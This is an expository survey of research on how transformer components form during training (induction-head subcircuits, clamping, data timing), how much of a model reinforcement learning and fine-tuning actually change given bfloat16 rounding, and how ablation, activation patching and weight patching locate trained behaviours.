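Singh and colleagues explain the sudden fall with a toy problem in which a network learns three vectors, a, b and c, through their product:

L = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (a*ᵢb*ⱼc*ₖ − aᵢbⱼcₖ)²

The starred vectors are the targets. The slope for each part of a contains values from b and c as factors, so if b and c are close to zero, a hardly changes, however large the error is. The same holds for b and c. When all three vectors are zero, every slope is zero, although the loss is far from its minimum.

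The simplest case replaces each vector with a single number. If all three targets are 1, all three numbers start at 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.01, the error starts at 0.999, but the slope for each number is only about −0.01. Gradient descent takes about 815 steps to remove the first 23 percent of the loss. The next 140 steps or so bring the loss down to 7 percent of its starting value. The update rule stays the same throughout, but learning speeds up because each number steepens the slopes of the other two as it grows, until the shrinking error slows all three down.

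Clamping removes this interaction by holding chosen parts at their final values throughout training. With one of the three numbers clamped at 1, training reaches the same final loss in about 280 steps instead of 955. With two clamped, it takes about 120 steps, and the plateau disappears because the loss falls exponentially from the beginning, by about 2 percent per step. Adding more interacting parts lengthens the plateau. If all the parts start near zero and grow together by a small amount ε, the loss falls in proportion to ε² with two parts and ε³ with three.

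### Clamping a transformer during training

Singh and colleagues then looked for parts of the transformer that behave like a, b and c. They kept a single second-layer head active and clamped different steps of its induction circuit from the start of training:

| What the researchers supplied | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a sudden fall |
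| Attention to the previous token in one first-layer head | Everything else | Much the same |
| All previous-token copying | Matching and label copying | Much sharper fall, about three-eighths as long |
| Label copying | Previous-token copying and matching | Short plateau, then a fall about a quarter as long |
| Previous-token copying and label copying | Matching | Closer to exponential |
| Previous-token copying and matching | Label copying | Smooth and exponential |

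One study concluded that three subcircuits interact to cause the sudden fall in loss. The first copies each token's information into the next position. The second matches the query character with the right position, and the third copies the label found there to the output. Earlier work had focused on the first two and often treated label copying as easy.

The evidence is strongest for label copying, which the network learned along a smooth curve when the other parts already worked. The curve for matching was only "more exponential" than before. Singh and colleagues did not train previous-token copying by itself, so the evidence for including it on the list is how much the curve changed when they supplied it. Supplying it also made the remaining task a little easier, because their method separated information that normally overlaps in the residual stream.

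The researchers clamped activations because fixing weights gave misleading results. When they fixed the first layer's weights at values from a trained network, the second layer learned quickly only if both networks had started from the same random weights. Two adequate components can therefore be incompatible. A first layer from a different start did the same job but represented its results in different directions, which the second layer then had to learn to use.

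Clamping during training also showed that copying improves smoothly when the network's other parts already work, which inspecting saved versions of a network can miss. When the researchers took saved versions from ordinary training, gave each one perfect matching, and measured how well it then copied labels, copying appeared to emerge suddenly. In ordinary training, the gradient for copying depends on the other parts, so copying improves abruptly when they do.

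A component can help others learn even when it is wrong, if it carries reliable information that they can use. When Singh and colleagues clamped one head's attention so that it favoured the right label less strongly, the rest of the network learned more slowly. When they made the head attend only to the wrong label, learning was smooth again, because the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

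### Different data delay different parts

The division into subcircuits also explains why some datasets delay the sudden fall in loss. Increasing the number of classes or labels delayed it, but the cause was not visible in the overall loss curve. When Singh and colleagues clamped the other parts of the network to isolate each subcircuit, they found that more classes slowed matching but not label copying, and more labels did the reverse. They suggest that the network needs more precise matching to tell more characters apart and more precise copying to reproduce more labels.

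When the researchers clamped only the first layer and let matching and label copying develop together, more classes and more labels both slowed learning, so the delays could no longer be separated. The induction head as a whole is therefore too coarse a unit to explain the delays, although it is a natural component for describing the finished network.

Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might make copying harder for language models and delay induction heads. They did not test this, and a language model's vocabulary differs from a set of five labels in many other ways.

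### Redundant heads

One induction head is enough for the character task, yet all eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour. After training, removing the strongest head reduced accuracy by only about 1 percent, and removing any other head had almost no effect. But with all the other second-layer heads removed, the strongest one reached about 98 percent accuracy. The other heads together could largely make up for its loss, so judging the strongest head by the effect of removing it would badly underestimate its ability to do the task.

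The first layer also had spare capacity. Three of its heads attended to the previous token, and each could supply input to at least one of the strongest induction heads, with one supplying three of them.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the extra heads mattered during learning by training the network again with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight heads. Each head learned the task to near-perfect accuracy, but more slowly than the full network. The extra heads are therefore unnecessary for the final behaviour, though they seem to speed up learning.

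The head that learned fastest when trained alone was also the first to form in the full network and became the strongest, as one would expect from a race. The rest of the order did not fit, since the second head to form in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues think the first head's presence may have helped the second learn sooner. To test this, they trained the first head with each of the others in turn. These pairs learned at close to the full network's speed, but the order still did not match the full network's.

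Singh and colleagues also asked whether later heads specialise in the errors that earlier ones leave, which is the simplest form of competition. Acting alone, the strongest head gave wrong answers on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. The other heads generally did worse on these sequences than on the rest, which suggests the sequences were simply hard. But when the researchers gave each head perfect attention, two weaker heads made almost no mistakes copying two labels that the strongest head copied less reliably. The researchers consider the evidence inconclusive.

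The paper relates the experiments with single heads to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin introduced in 2018 in work on training pruned networks. A "lottery ticket" is a subnetwork that is sufficient for the task, largely because of its random initial weights. The hypothesis anticipated the finding that a small part of a network can learn a task alone. In these experiments, however, all eight heads could learn the task alone, and their initial weights mainly affected how soon each one did.

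### Strategies that share a layer

Components can also compete with and depend on one another at the same time. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a similar character task with 12,800 classes, but gave each class a permanent label, so the network could either look up the answer in the sequence or use what it had memorised.

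The network first learned to look up the answer, and then this ability faded. It ended with a mixed strategy, recalling the query's usual label and picking that label out of the sequence, whichever character it was beside. The researchers could tell the strategies apart by swapping the two labels in a sequence, because the lookup strategy then gives the swapped label while the later strategy gives the memorised one.

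The two strategies shared the second layer, which hardly changed during the switch. When the researchers put its final weights into copies of the network from earlier in training, the copies behaved almost as they had before, except those from the initial plateau. The strategies competed for the first layer, where heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position.

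Sharing helped the lookup strategy to form. On data that only this strategy could solve, a new network stayed on a plateau for a long time, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it a fixed second layer from a network that had ended up with the memorising strategy. That network had passed through the lookup stage, which might have explained the benefit, so they trained another network on data that only the memorising strategy could solve. Its second layer also enabled lookup, but only if they took it between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Before that the layer had not developed enough, and afterwards it had probably become too specialised.

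Their toy model extends the product of three vectors:

L = (‖a*b*c* − abc‖² + μ) · ‖d*b*c* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

Here b and c stand for the shared second layer, and a and d for the two competing uses of the first layer. The α term penalises having both a and d, and μ gives the strategy that uses d a long-run advantage. d is made larger so that it learns more slowly. In simulations, a nearly reaches its target, then returns to zero as d catches up.

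Because the researchers built these preferences into the model, its match with the transformer shows only that such interactions are enough to produce the effect. But the model also led to a new experiment. Lookup forms faster than the memorising strategy, so it should persist if it becomes equally good in the long run. Singh and colleagues made the matching character in the sequence identical to the query, instead of just a member of the same class, and lookup no longer faded. The same change also prevented fading in 12-layer transformers with MLPs.

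### The timing of training data

If a component can learn only once its partners work, the effect of an example should depend on when it appears. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measured this effect with a quantity called the Bayesian influence function:

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

The covariance measures whether the losses on examples i and j rise and fall together as the weights vary around their current values. If they do, the influence is negative, and learning one example should help with the other. The researchers repeat the measurement throughout training.

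They first tried it on a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network separated animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Removing "dog" for 100 epochs (passes through the data) harmed the learning of "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. "Dog" therefore helped the network learn "cat" while it was learning what the two have in common, but interfered once it had to tell them apart.

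Lee and colleagues then trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on ordinary text for 15,000 steps. They multiplied the loss on induction tokens, meaning tokens that complete a pair already seen in the text, by four for 500 steps at a time. The runs had the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, so they differed only in when the extra weight applied. The paper refers to five runs but lists six starting points:

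| Start of the 500 steps | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed or disrupted their formation |
| Step 2,000 | Little change in timing |
| After step 2,000 | Accelerated their formation, most clearly from steps 4,000 and 5,000 |

Without any intervention, the heads formed at around step 7,000. The late interventions brought this forward to as early as step 5,000.

The three-vector toy problem explains why extra weight has little effect before the parts of the circuit are in place, but not why it does harm, since a larger gradient would shorten the toy problem's plateau too. Competition might explain the harm. Early extra weight could strengthen some cruder way of predicting repeated tokens, leaving less error for the induction circuit to learn from. Lee and colleagues did not test for such a competing mechanism. Their measure shows that the losses on different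 induction tokens interfered with one another early in training, but it does not identify the components responsible.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used a model of the same size but reweighted its training data from the beginning. They estimated how sensitive each attention head was to each kind of token, and used the estimates to find the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. Giving these tokens more weight sped up the circuit's formation, and giving them less delayed or prevented it. This does not necessarily conflict with the harm Lee and colleagues found, because Wang and Murfet chose their tokens differently and did not limit the change to a brief early period.

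### Larger models

Olsson and colleagues showed that induction heads also form abruptly in larger language models, and the timing seems to depend more on the data than on the size of the network. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation using only batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the text and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second.

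Experiments on trained models give mixed evidence of redundancy. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the effect of removing the strongest induction head from several small open models. The effect on copying was statistically significant in three models with 125 to 410 million parameters, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least comparable damage, so the head was not the only important part of that layer.

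Removing all the induction heads at once has a much larger effect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, after this removal, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted sequences of artificial tokens no better than chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but remained above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These results would be expected if many heads can do the same job, but they don't show whether the heads competed or helped one another during training.

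The evidence for the three subcircuits is much narrower because Singh and colleagues obtained it from two-layer networks on an artificial task. Each clamped training step takes about three times as much computation as the corresponding measurement on a saved copy of the network, though isolated parts need far fewer steps to learn. Researchers must also know what a circuit computes, and roughly how, before they can supply one part of it and train the rest, which is a bigger obstacle for larger models than the added computation.

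## How much of a language model does fine-tuning change?

Clamping is seldom practical in a model with billions of weights, but comparing the weights before and after fine-tuning takes little compute. Developers of open models often publish both versions, so anyone can count the changed weights without training a model.

### Counting the weights that stay the same

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for a range of published models. Their measure, update sparsity, is the share of parameters that are the same in both versions:

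sparsity = 1 − (number of changed parameters) / (total number of parameters)

A weight counts as unchanged here if its values before and after fine-tuning differ by no more than 0.00001. Sparsity describes only the difference between the original and fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned model itself need not be sparse, because an unchanged weight keeps its earlier value, which need not be zero.

In the ten models of the main comparison, reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the parameters unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no supervised stage beforehand, had 86.0 percent of its parameters unchanged.

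"Reinforcement learning" here includes direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which were used to train several of the ten models. These methods use a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers instead of grading answers that the model writes during training.

A small share of a large model's weights is still a large number. DPO changed 18.6 percent of the weights in one 8-billion-parameter model, or about 1.5 billion.

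The tolerance also matters more for some models than for others. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the most extreme update sparsity falls from 96.0 to 71.8 percent, and another model's falls from 80.8 to 52.5 percent. A third model's barely changes, from 68.5 to 68.1 percent. The appendix also lists a model with an update sparsity of 53 percent at the usual tolerance, well below the main range.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes were not concentrated in any particular layer or type of matrix. The main exception was the layer normalization parameters, which rescale the vectors inside the network and hardly changed. In the four models they checked, the matrices of changes had on average more than 99 percent of the highest possible rank.

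A change can be sparse and still have high rank. Changing only the 1,000 diagonal entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix affects 0.1 percent of its weights, but the change has rank 1,000. Conversely, a low-rank adapter can alter all million weights with a rank-one change.

### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then asked whether training only the changed weights would be enough. They fully fine-tuned a model and listed the weights that had changed. Then they trained the starting model again on the same data with the same settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight not on the list.

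Mukherjee and colleagues did this retraining once with DPO and once with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also estimates rewards for the steps within an answer. The retrained models did at least as well as the fully trained ones on every test, averaging 41.9 compared with 40.3 for DPO, and 72.2 compared with 69.8 for PRIME. The researchers also claim that retraining leads to nearly the same weights, which goes further than the lottery ticket hypothesis.

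The evidence for this second claim is weaker than it looks. With the usual tolerance, 94.0 percent of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME. But the frozen weights match automatically, because they hardly moved in the first run and could not move in the second. If 80 percent of the weights were frozen, 70 percent of the retrained weights would have matched for DPO and only about half for PRIME. All the weights matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't say how many weights had moved that far from their starting values.

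The experiment shows that training can work without updating the other weights. But a different set of weights might have worked too, since the experiment didn't compare the listed weights with a random list of the same length.

Separate training runs also tended to change the same weights. When only the random seed differed, 60.5 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance. The overlap remained well above chance when the seed, the data and the algorithm all differed. However, the chance figure is correct only if every weight is equally likely to change, and there are good reasons to doubt this.

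### Training on text the model might have written

Mukherjee and colleagues think updates are sparse mainly because the training data is close to what the model would generate. Reinforcement learning usually trains on such data, since the model generates its own answers, but supervised fine-tuning usually doesn't.

Their best evidence comes from cases that separate the training method from how close the data is to what the model already produces. In rejection sampling, the model writes many answers, a checker keeps the good ones, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model on those. This left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged in one model and 69.4 percent in another. DPO normally follows a round of supervised fine-tuning that brings the model close to the data. Without that round, DPO left only about 7 percent of the weights unchanged.

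Mukherjee and colleagues also tested a common penalty that discourages the model from drifting away from its starting behaviour. With the penalty, 69.8 percent of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8 percent without it, so the penalty had little effect on how many weights changed.

These comparisons make it hard to attribute the sparsity to reinforcement learning itself. But they don't isolate the effect of the data, because many of the models came from different developers, who haven't published all their training settings. The learning rate is an obvious alternative explanation, since developers typically use smaller learning rates for reinforcement learning than for supervised fine-tuning.

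### Changes too small to store

The learning rate matters because of how computers store weights. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values is wider for larger weights. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where the gap is 1/8192, or about 0.00012.

Training programs usually keep a second copy of each weight in a much more precise 32-bit format. The optimizer updates this copy, and the program rounds it to bfloat16 whenever it runs the model.

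Suppose the 32-bit copy of the 0.02 weight starts exactly at a stored bfloat16 value, and every step adds 0.000001. The stored value changes only after the copy has moved half a gap, or 0.000061, which takes about 61 steps in the same direction. Steps ten times as large need only about 6. The same calculation for other weights gives:

| Size of the weight | Gap between stored values | Steps of 0.000001 needed | Steps of 0.00001 needed |
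|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | about 490 | about 49 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 61 | about 6 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | about 8 | 1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00000095 | 1 | 1 |

If each step goes up or down at random, 400 steps of 0.000001 typically move a weight by only about 0.00002, so the 0.02 weight would usually end with the same stored value it started with. Without the 32-bit copy, even steps in a constant direction would have no effect, because rounding would erase each one before the next.

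In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO and a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99 percent of all weights kept the same bfloat16 value.

The sizes of the weights explain most of this. Adam's steps are usually about as large as the learning rate, and the median weight in these models was between 0.010 and 0.018. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that the size of the weights alone would hide 95 to 98 percent of the changes at any one step.

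Mukherjee and colleagues inferred from saved versions of a model that about 70 percent of its weights had stayed untouched throughout training. Saved bfloat16 weights can't show this, because rounding may already have removed the changes.

Rounding also complicates the explanation based on training data. Text the model already predicts well gives small gradients, but small gradients alone would not make Adam's steps much smaller. The steps do shrink if a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, because Adam averages recent gradients and they cancel. Data close to the model's own outputs might cause these sign changes, but neither group measured this.

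In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the role of rounding by raising the learning rate, which removed most of the sparsity. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which storing the weights in a 32-bit format removed most of the sparsity but did not improve the model's performance on its task.

### Why some weights change visibly

Rounding at a single step only partly explains why so many weights stay the same over a whole run. If each step visibly changed a random 1 percent of the weights, only about 2 percent would go 400 steps without a visible change. Actual runs leave far more weights unchanged, so the visible changes must either fall on the same weights repeatedly or reverse themselves.

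Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the pretrained weights. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answers, and their explanation has three parts:

1. Each step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly, because the model learns from its own answers and the algorithms limit how far one step can go.
2. A pretrained weight matrix amplifies its input much more along some directions than along others. Changes along the strongest directions would have a large effect on the output, so a step that may change the output only slightly mostly follows weaker ones.
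3. Rounding then hides the smallest changes, which makes the pattern look like sparsity.

Several measurements fit this account. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the strongest directions of the weight matrices much more than reinforcement learning did. This was also true of two models trained from the same 14-billion-parameter model, one by each method, that reached similar mathematics scores.

The changed weights also formed a pattern. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report in detail, 55 to 60 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. The changes often lay in stripes along whole rows or columns. Small weights changed more often than expected by chance, while "principal weights", the largest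 entries in a low-rank approximation of the matrix, changed less often.

Rounding alone would produce part of this pattern, since a small weight needs fewer steps to reach the next stored value. It would also make separate runs overlap, because they start with the same small weights.

To test the role of geometry directly, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model, making compensating changes so that the layers still computed the same function. In one of the layers, they also shuffled the attention heads. After reinforcement learning, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others.

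Zhu and colleagues consider this strong causal evidence that geometry determines where the changes go. But the overlap would probably have fallen even if training had changed the layers' function in the same way, because a rotation spreads each change over different stored weights. The test shows that two networks computing the same function can have different lists of changed weights, so the list depends partly on the choice of weights used to represent that function.

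In a more direct test of which weights need to change, Zhu and colleagues restricted updates to a subset of weights chosen from the pretrained model. Training progressed most slowly when it updated only the half that ranked highest as principal weights. When it updated only the small and non-principal weights, about 70 percent of the total, it closely followed ordinary training and reached similar accuracy. This supports their account, but principal weights are presumably larger than average, so rounding would also hide more of the updates to them.

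### Shared positions and unrelated directions

Researchers sometimes merge separately trained models by averaging their weights or adding up their changes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning merge poorly, which is unexpected if reinforcement learning changes only a few weights. On a set of school mathematics problems, two supervised models with 7 billion parameters had a mean score of 86.5 percent, and the model made by averaging them scored 94.2 percent. Two models trained by reinforcement learning had a mean score of 89.1 percent, but averaging them lowered the score to 82.4 percent.

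Wu and colleagues report two findings that seem to conflict with those of Mukherjee and colleagues. The first concerns where reinforcement learning changes a model, and here the two studies largely agree. Wu and colleagues found most of the changes in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every layer. But Wu and colleagues also counted the matrices at the two ends of the model, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, and these changed little. Between the two ends, the amount of change hardly depended on depth.

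The other apparent conflict is about how similar separate runs are. Wu and colleagues found that the changes from two runs were nearly orthogonal (their cosine similarity was close to zero). Cosine similarity is 1 if two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated. Mukherjee and colleagues had found substantial overlap in which weights changed, regardless of the direction of the change. Suppose one run changes four weights by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and another changes the same weights by +1, −1, +1 and −1. The overlap is complete, but the cosine similarity is zero.

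The results were similar for the two 7-billion-parameter models. About 11.5 percent of the weights changed in both runs, compared with the 3.3 percent expected by chance given how many weights each run changed. Just under half of these shared weights changed in opposite directions in the two runs, which is about what would happen if the directions were random.

Two fine-tuning runs can, however, move most of the weights they both change in the same direction. Wu and colleagues also merged two smaller models, one trained on mathematics and the other on code. Of all the weights, 18.5 percent changed in both runs, but only 1.9 percent changed in opposite directions, so about nine in ten of the shared changes went in the same direction. The two models came from overlapping teams, and a similar training recipe might explain this. Averaging the models still reduced the score on one coding test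 from 36.6 to 15.2 percent, so opposing changes can't be the only reason that merging fails.

The choice of measure also has a large effect on how many weights appear unchanged. For the same two models, Wu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.00001 and found that 77.4 and 70.3 percent of the weights were unchanged. Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its bfloat16 value was identical, and found that 53.8 and 45.5 percent were.

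A fixed tolerance is unreliable because it ignores the size of the weight. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, although bfloat16 can easily tell the two values apart. The four studies give these ranges:

| Study | Counted as unchanged | Period | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Difference of at most 0.00001 | Whole run | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
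| Wu and colleagues | Difference of at most 0.00001 | Whole run | 46.5–85.7% | 2.3–60.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Identical bfloat16 value | Whole run | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Identical bfloat16 value | One step | About 99% | Not measured |

By either whole-run measure, reinforcement learning usually leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does. But the ranges overlap in Wu and colleagues' results, where supervised training left 60.4 percent of one model's weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 46.5 percent of another's.

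### What a count of changed weights can show

If a model runs in bfloat16, weights with the same bfloat16 value before and after training cannot account for any difference in its output. Copying only the changed values into the original model would reproduce the fine-tuned model exactly. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the changed values to update copies of a model on other computers during training. Each update to a 7-billion-parameter model was about 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes, and every copy matched the model being trained bit for bit.

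The number of weights that fine-tuning changes is an upper limit on how many carry the new behaviour, but it does not show how few would be enough to produce it.

A low count of changed weights also doesn't mean that training singled out a functional component. "Subnetwork" in the title of Mukherjee and colleagues' paper means the set of weights that changed, and those weights were scattered through nearly every matrix in the model. Which weights are in the set depends on the learning rate, the number format and the size of each weight, none of which describes what the weights do. In the 32-bit experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, nearly all the weights changed, and the model was no better at its task.

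The high rank of the changes is also only weak evidence that the new behaviour requires a high-rank change. Rounding removes small changes one weight at a time, which can turn a low-rank change into one of nearly full rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that rank-one adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning, so the behaviour may need a much simpler change than ordinary training makes.

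## How can one test which component carries a trained behaviour?

To find out which changed weights produce a new behaviour, researchers alter only one part of a network and measure the effect on the output.

A causal graph helps show what such an experiment tests. It has a node for each quantity and an arrow from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. An intervention sets one node to a chosen value, regardless of the nodes before it, and the nodes after it respond as usual. If a neuron is active whenever a model refuses a request, the neuron may cause the refusal, or an earlier component may cause both. A researcher can't distinguish these cases just by observing the neuron, but can do so by switching it off and checking whether the model still refuses.

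### What the model uses and what training needed

Two causal graphs matter here. The first describes a single forward pass, in which the input and the fixed weights determine the activations, layer by layer, and the last layer determines the output. The second describes training, in which the data and current weights produce a gradient, the gradient produces new weights, and the new weights determine the model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning adds an arrow from behaviour back to data, because the model trains on answers it has written.

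Intervening on a trained model's forward pass tests whether the model uses a component. To test whether training needed to change that component, one can freeze it and train the model again. The two tests can give different answers, as they do for the two-path network from the first section. Ordinary training brings that network's output to about 1.00 in three steps, with 0.96 coming from path 1 and 0.04 from path 2, so removing path 1 afterwards removes nearly all the output. If we train the network again with path 1 frozen at its starting values, where it contributes 0.50, path 2 learns to supply what is missing. The output reaches 0.98 after 12 steps, so training did not need to change path 1, even though the network produced by ordinary training depends on it.

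Clamping and setting chosen gradients to zero are both interventions on the training graph. Mukherjee and colleagues set gradients to zero when they retrained only the weights that had changed. These experiments are harder to interpret in reinforcement learning, because freezing a component changes the answers the model writes, and therefore the data from which every other component learns. Replaying the answers from an earlier run would remove this change in the data.

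Intervening on training requires a new training run each time, whereas intervening on a finished model may require only a forward pass. Most of the available evidence is therefore about what trained models use.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with another value, then measures how much of the behaviour disappears. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues list three choices for that value: zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on a different input. If the behaviour disappears, the component is necessary for it, at least while the other components work normally.

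Activation patching uses two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" (the clean prompt) and "The capital of Italy is" (the corrupted prompt). The researcher records the activations on the clean prompt, then runs the corrupted prompt with one activation replaced by its recorded value, and measures how far the model's answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If the replacement fully restores "Paris", that activation is sufficient to produce the answer in the corrupted run.

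One can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether an activation is necessary. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda call the clean-to-corrupted direction "denoising" and the reverse "noising".

Activation patching detects only components whose activations differ between the prompts. A head that responds to questions about capitals would have much the same activation whether the question was about France or Italy, so patching it would have little effect even if the model could not answer without it.

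Replacing a component's activation changes the input of every later component that receives it. Path patching changes only what the component sends to one of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes it as an extension of patching to the connections in the computational graph. Conmy and colleagues automated this kind of testing. Their program starts at the output, finds the incoming connections that matter, and then repeats the test on the components they come from.

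### When one of two components is enough

A case with two components shows how these tests can mislead. Suppose fine-tuning gives a model two new components, A and B. In one version, either component alone is enough for the new behaviour, while in the other the model needs both.

| Intervention | Either A or B is enough | Both A and B are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A from the fine-tuned model | No loss | Complete loss |
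| Remove A and B from the fine-tuned model | Complete loss | Complete loss |
| Add A to the base model | Complete recovery | No recovery |
| Add A and B to the base model | Complete recovery | Complete recovery |

When either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, removing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, although together they account for all of it. When both are needed, adding them one at a time gives the same false impression. Heimersheim and Nanda reach the same conclusion for activation patching, where noising finds both components if the circuit needs both, and denoising finds both if either is enough. Researchers don't know in advance which case they have, so they need to test both removing and adding components.

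In the induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied, one component was almost enough. The network did almost as well without its strongest head, and it also did almost as well when that head was the only one in its layer.

### Patching from one model into another

Activation patching between two prompts explains how one model treats them differently. To study a trained behaviour, researchers can instead give the same prompt to the base model and its fine-tuned version, and copy something from one into the other. The restoration score then expresses the effect as a share of the full difference between the models:

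restoration = [F(patched) − F(base)] / [F(fine-tuned) − F(base)]

F can be any measure of the behaviour. If the base model follows an instruction on 20 percent of prompts, the fine-tuned model on 80 percent, and the patched model on 50 percent, the score is 0.5. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It becomes unreliable when F is nearly the same for the base and fine-tuned models, because the denominator is then close to zero.

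Researchers can copy either activations or weights:

| Method | What the researcher replaces | What a large effect supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A component's activation or weights, with a neutral or unrelated value | The component is necessary |
| Activation patching, clean into corrupted | An activation, with its value on the clean prompt | The activation is sufficient |
| Activation patching, corrupted into clean | An activation, with its value on the corrupted prompt | The activation is necessary |
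| Path patching | What one component sends to another | The connection is necessary or sufficient, depending on the direction |
| Cross-model activation patching | An activation in the base model, with its value in the fine-tuned model | The activation is sufficient |
| Weight patching | A component's weights in the base model, with its fine-tuned weights | The change in those weights is sufficient |

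Copying a component's base-model weights into the fine-tuned model would test whether the change in those weights is necessary for the trained behaviour. The conclusion may not hold if the rest of the network changes after the experiment.

### A signal written elsewhere

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that activation patching cannot show where fine-tuning stored a behaviour. A component may have a large effect because it collects or amplifies a signal from earlier components, even if fine-tuning hardly changed its own weights.

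A chain of two weights makes the argument concrete. The first component multiplies the input by u, the second multiplies the result by v, and the input is 1:

y = v · u

Suppose fine-tuning raises the first component's weight, u, from 0.1 to 1 and leaves the second component's weight, v, at 1, so the output rises from 0.1 to 1. Copying either component's activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model restores the whole difference, even though the second component only passes on what the first one learned. Copying weights instead distinguishes the two components, because only copying u restores the difference.

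Weight patching can also mislead when the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose a model's output is the product uv, and fine-tuning raises both u and v from 0.1 to 1, so the output rises from 0.01 to 1. Copying only the fine-tuned u into the original model raises the output to 0.1, a restoration score of 9 percent, and copying only v does the same. Copying both restores 100 percent. The remaining 82 percent requires both changes, so a component can score low on its own and still be important to the trained behaviour.

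### How weight patching measures an instruction

Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following, using base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Their six tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters or avoiding commas.

It is hard to score a long, free-form answer after every patch, so they measured an internal state instead:

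1. They ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it.
2. They averaged the difference in the residual stream at a chosen position, which gave one direction per layer.
3. They added each direction to the base model's activations and kept the one that best restored the instructed behaviour. The best layers were in the middle or later part of the network, such as layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model.
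4. They defined F(M, x) as the similarity between this direction and the state of model M on prompt x.

The score for a component c is the restoration formula averaged over prompts:

E(c) = average over x of [F(base with c's fine-tuned weights, x) − F(base, x)] / [F(fine-tuned, x) − F(base, x)]

The components are attention heads and MLP neurons. For a neuron, Sun and colleagues copied the weights that determine when it is active and what it writes to the residual stream. For a head, they copied only the query and output weights, because in many models several heads share the same key and value weights. The head scores therefore do not measure the effect of changes to keys and values.

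The 3-billion-parameter model has about 229,000 MLP neurons, and patching them one at a time is slow. A gradient gives an approximate score for all of them at once:

F(base with c's fine-tuned weights, x) − F(base, x) ≈ Σ Δθₚ · ∂F(base, x)/∂θₚ

The sum covers the weights p in component c, and Δθₚ is how much fine-tuning changed each one. This is the first-order formula from the first section, with F in place of the loss. Like the original, it can be inaccurate over a long step, and here the step is the whole of fine-tuning.

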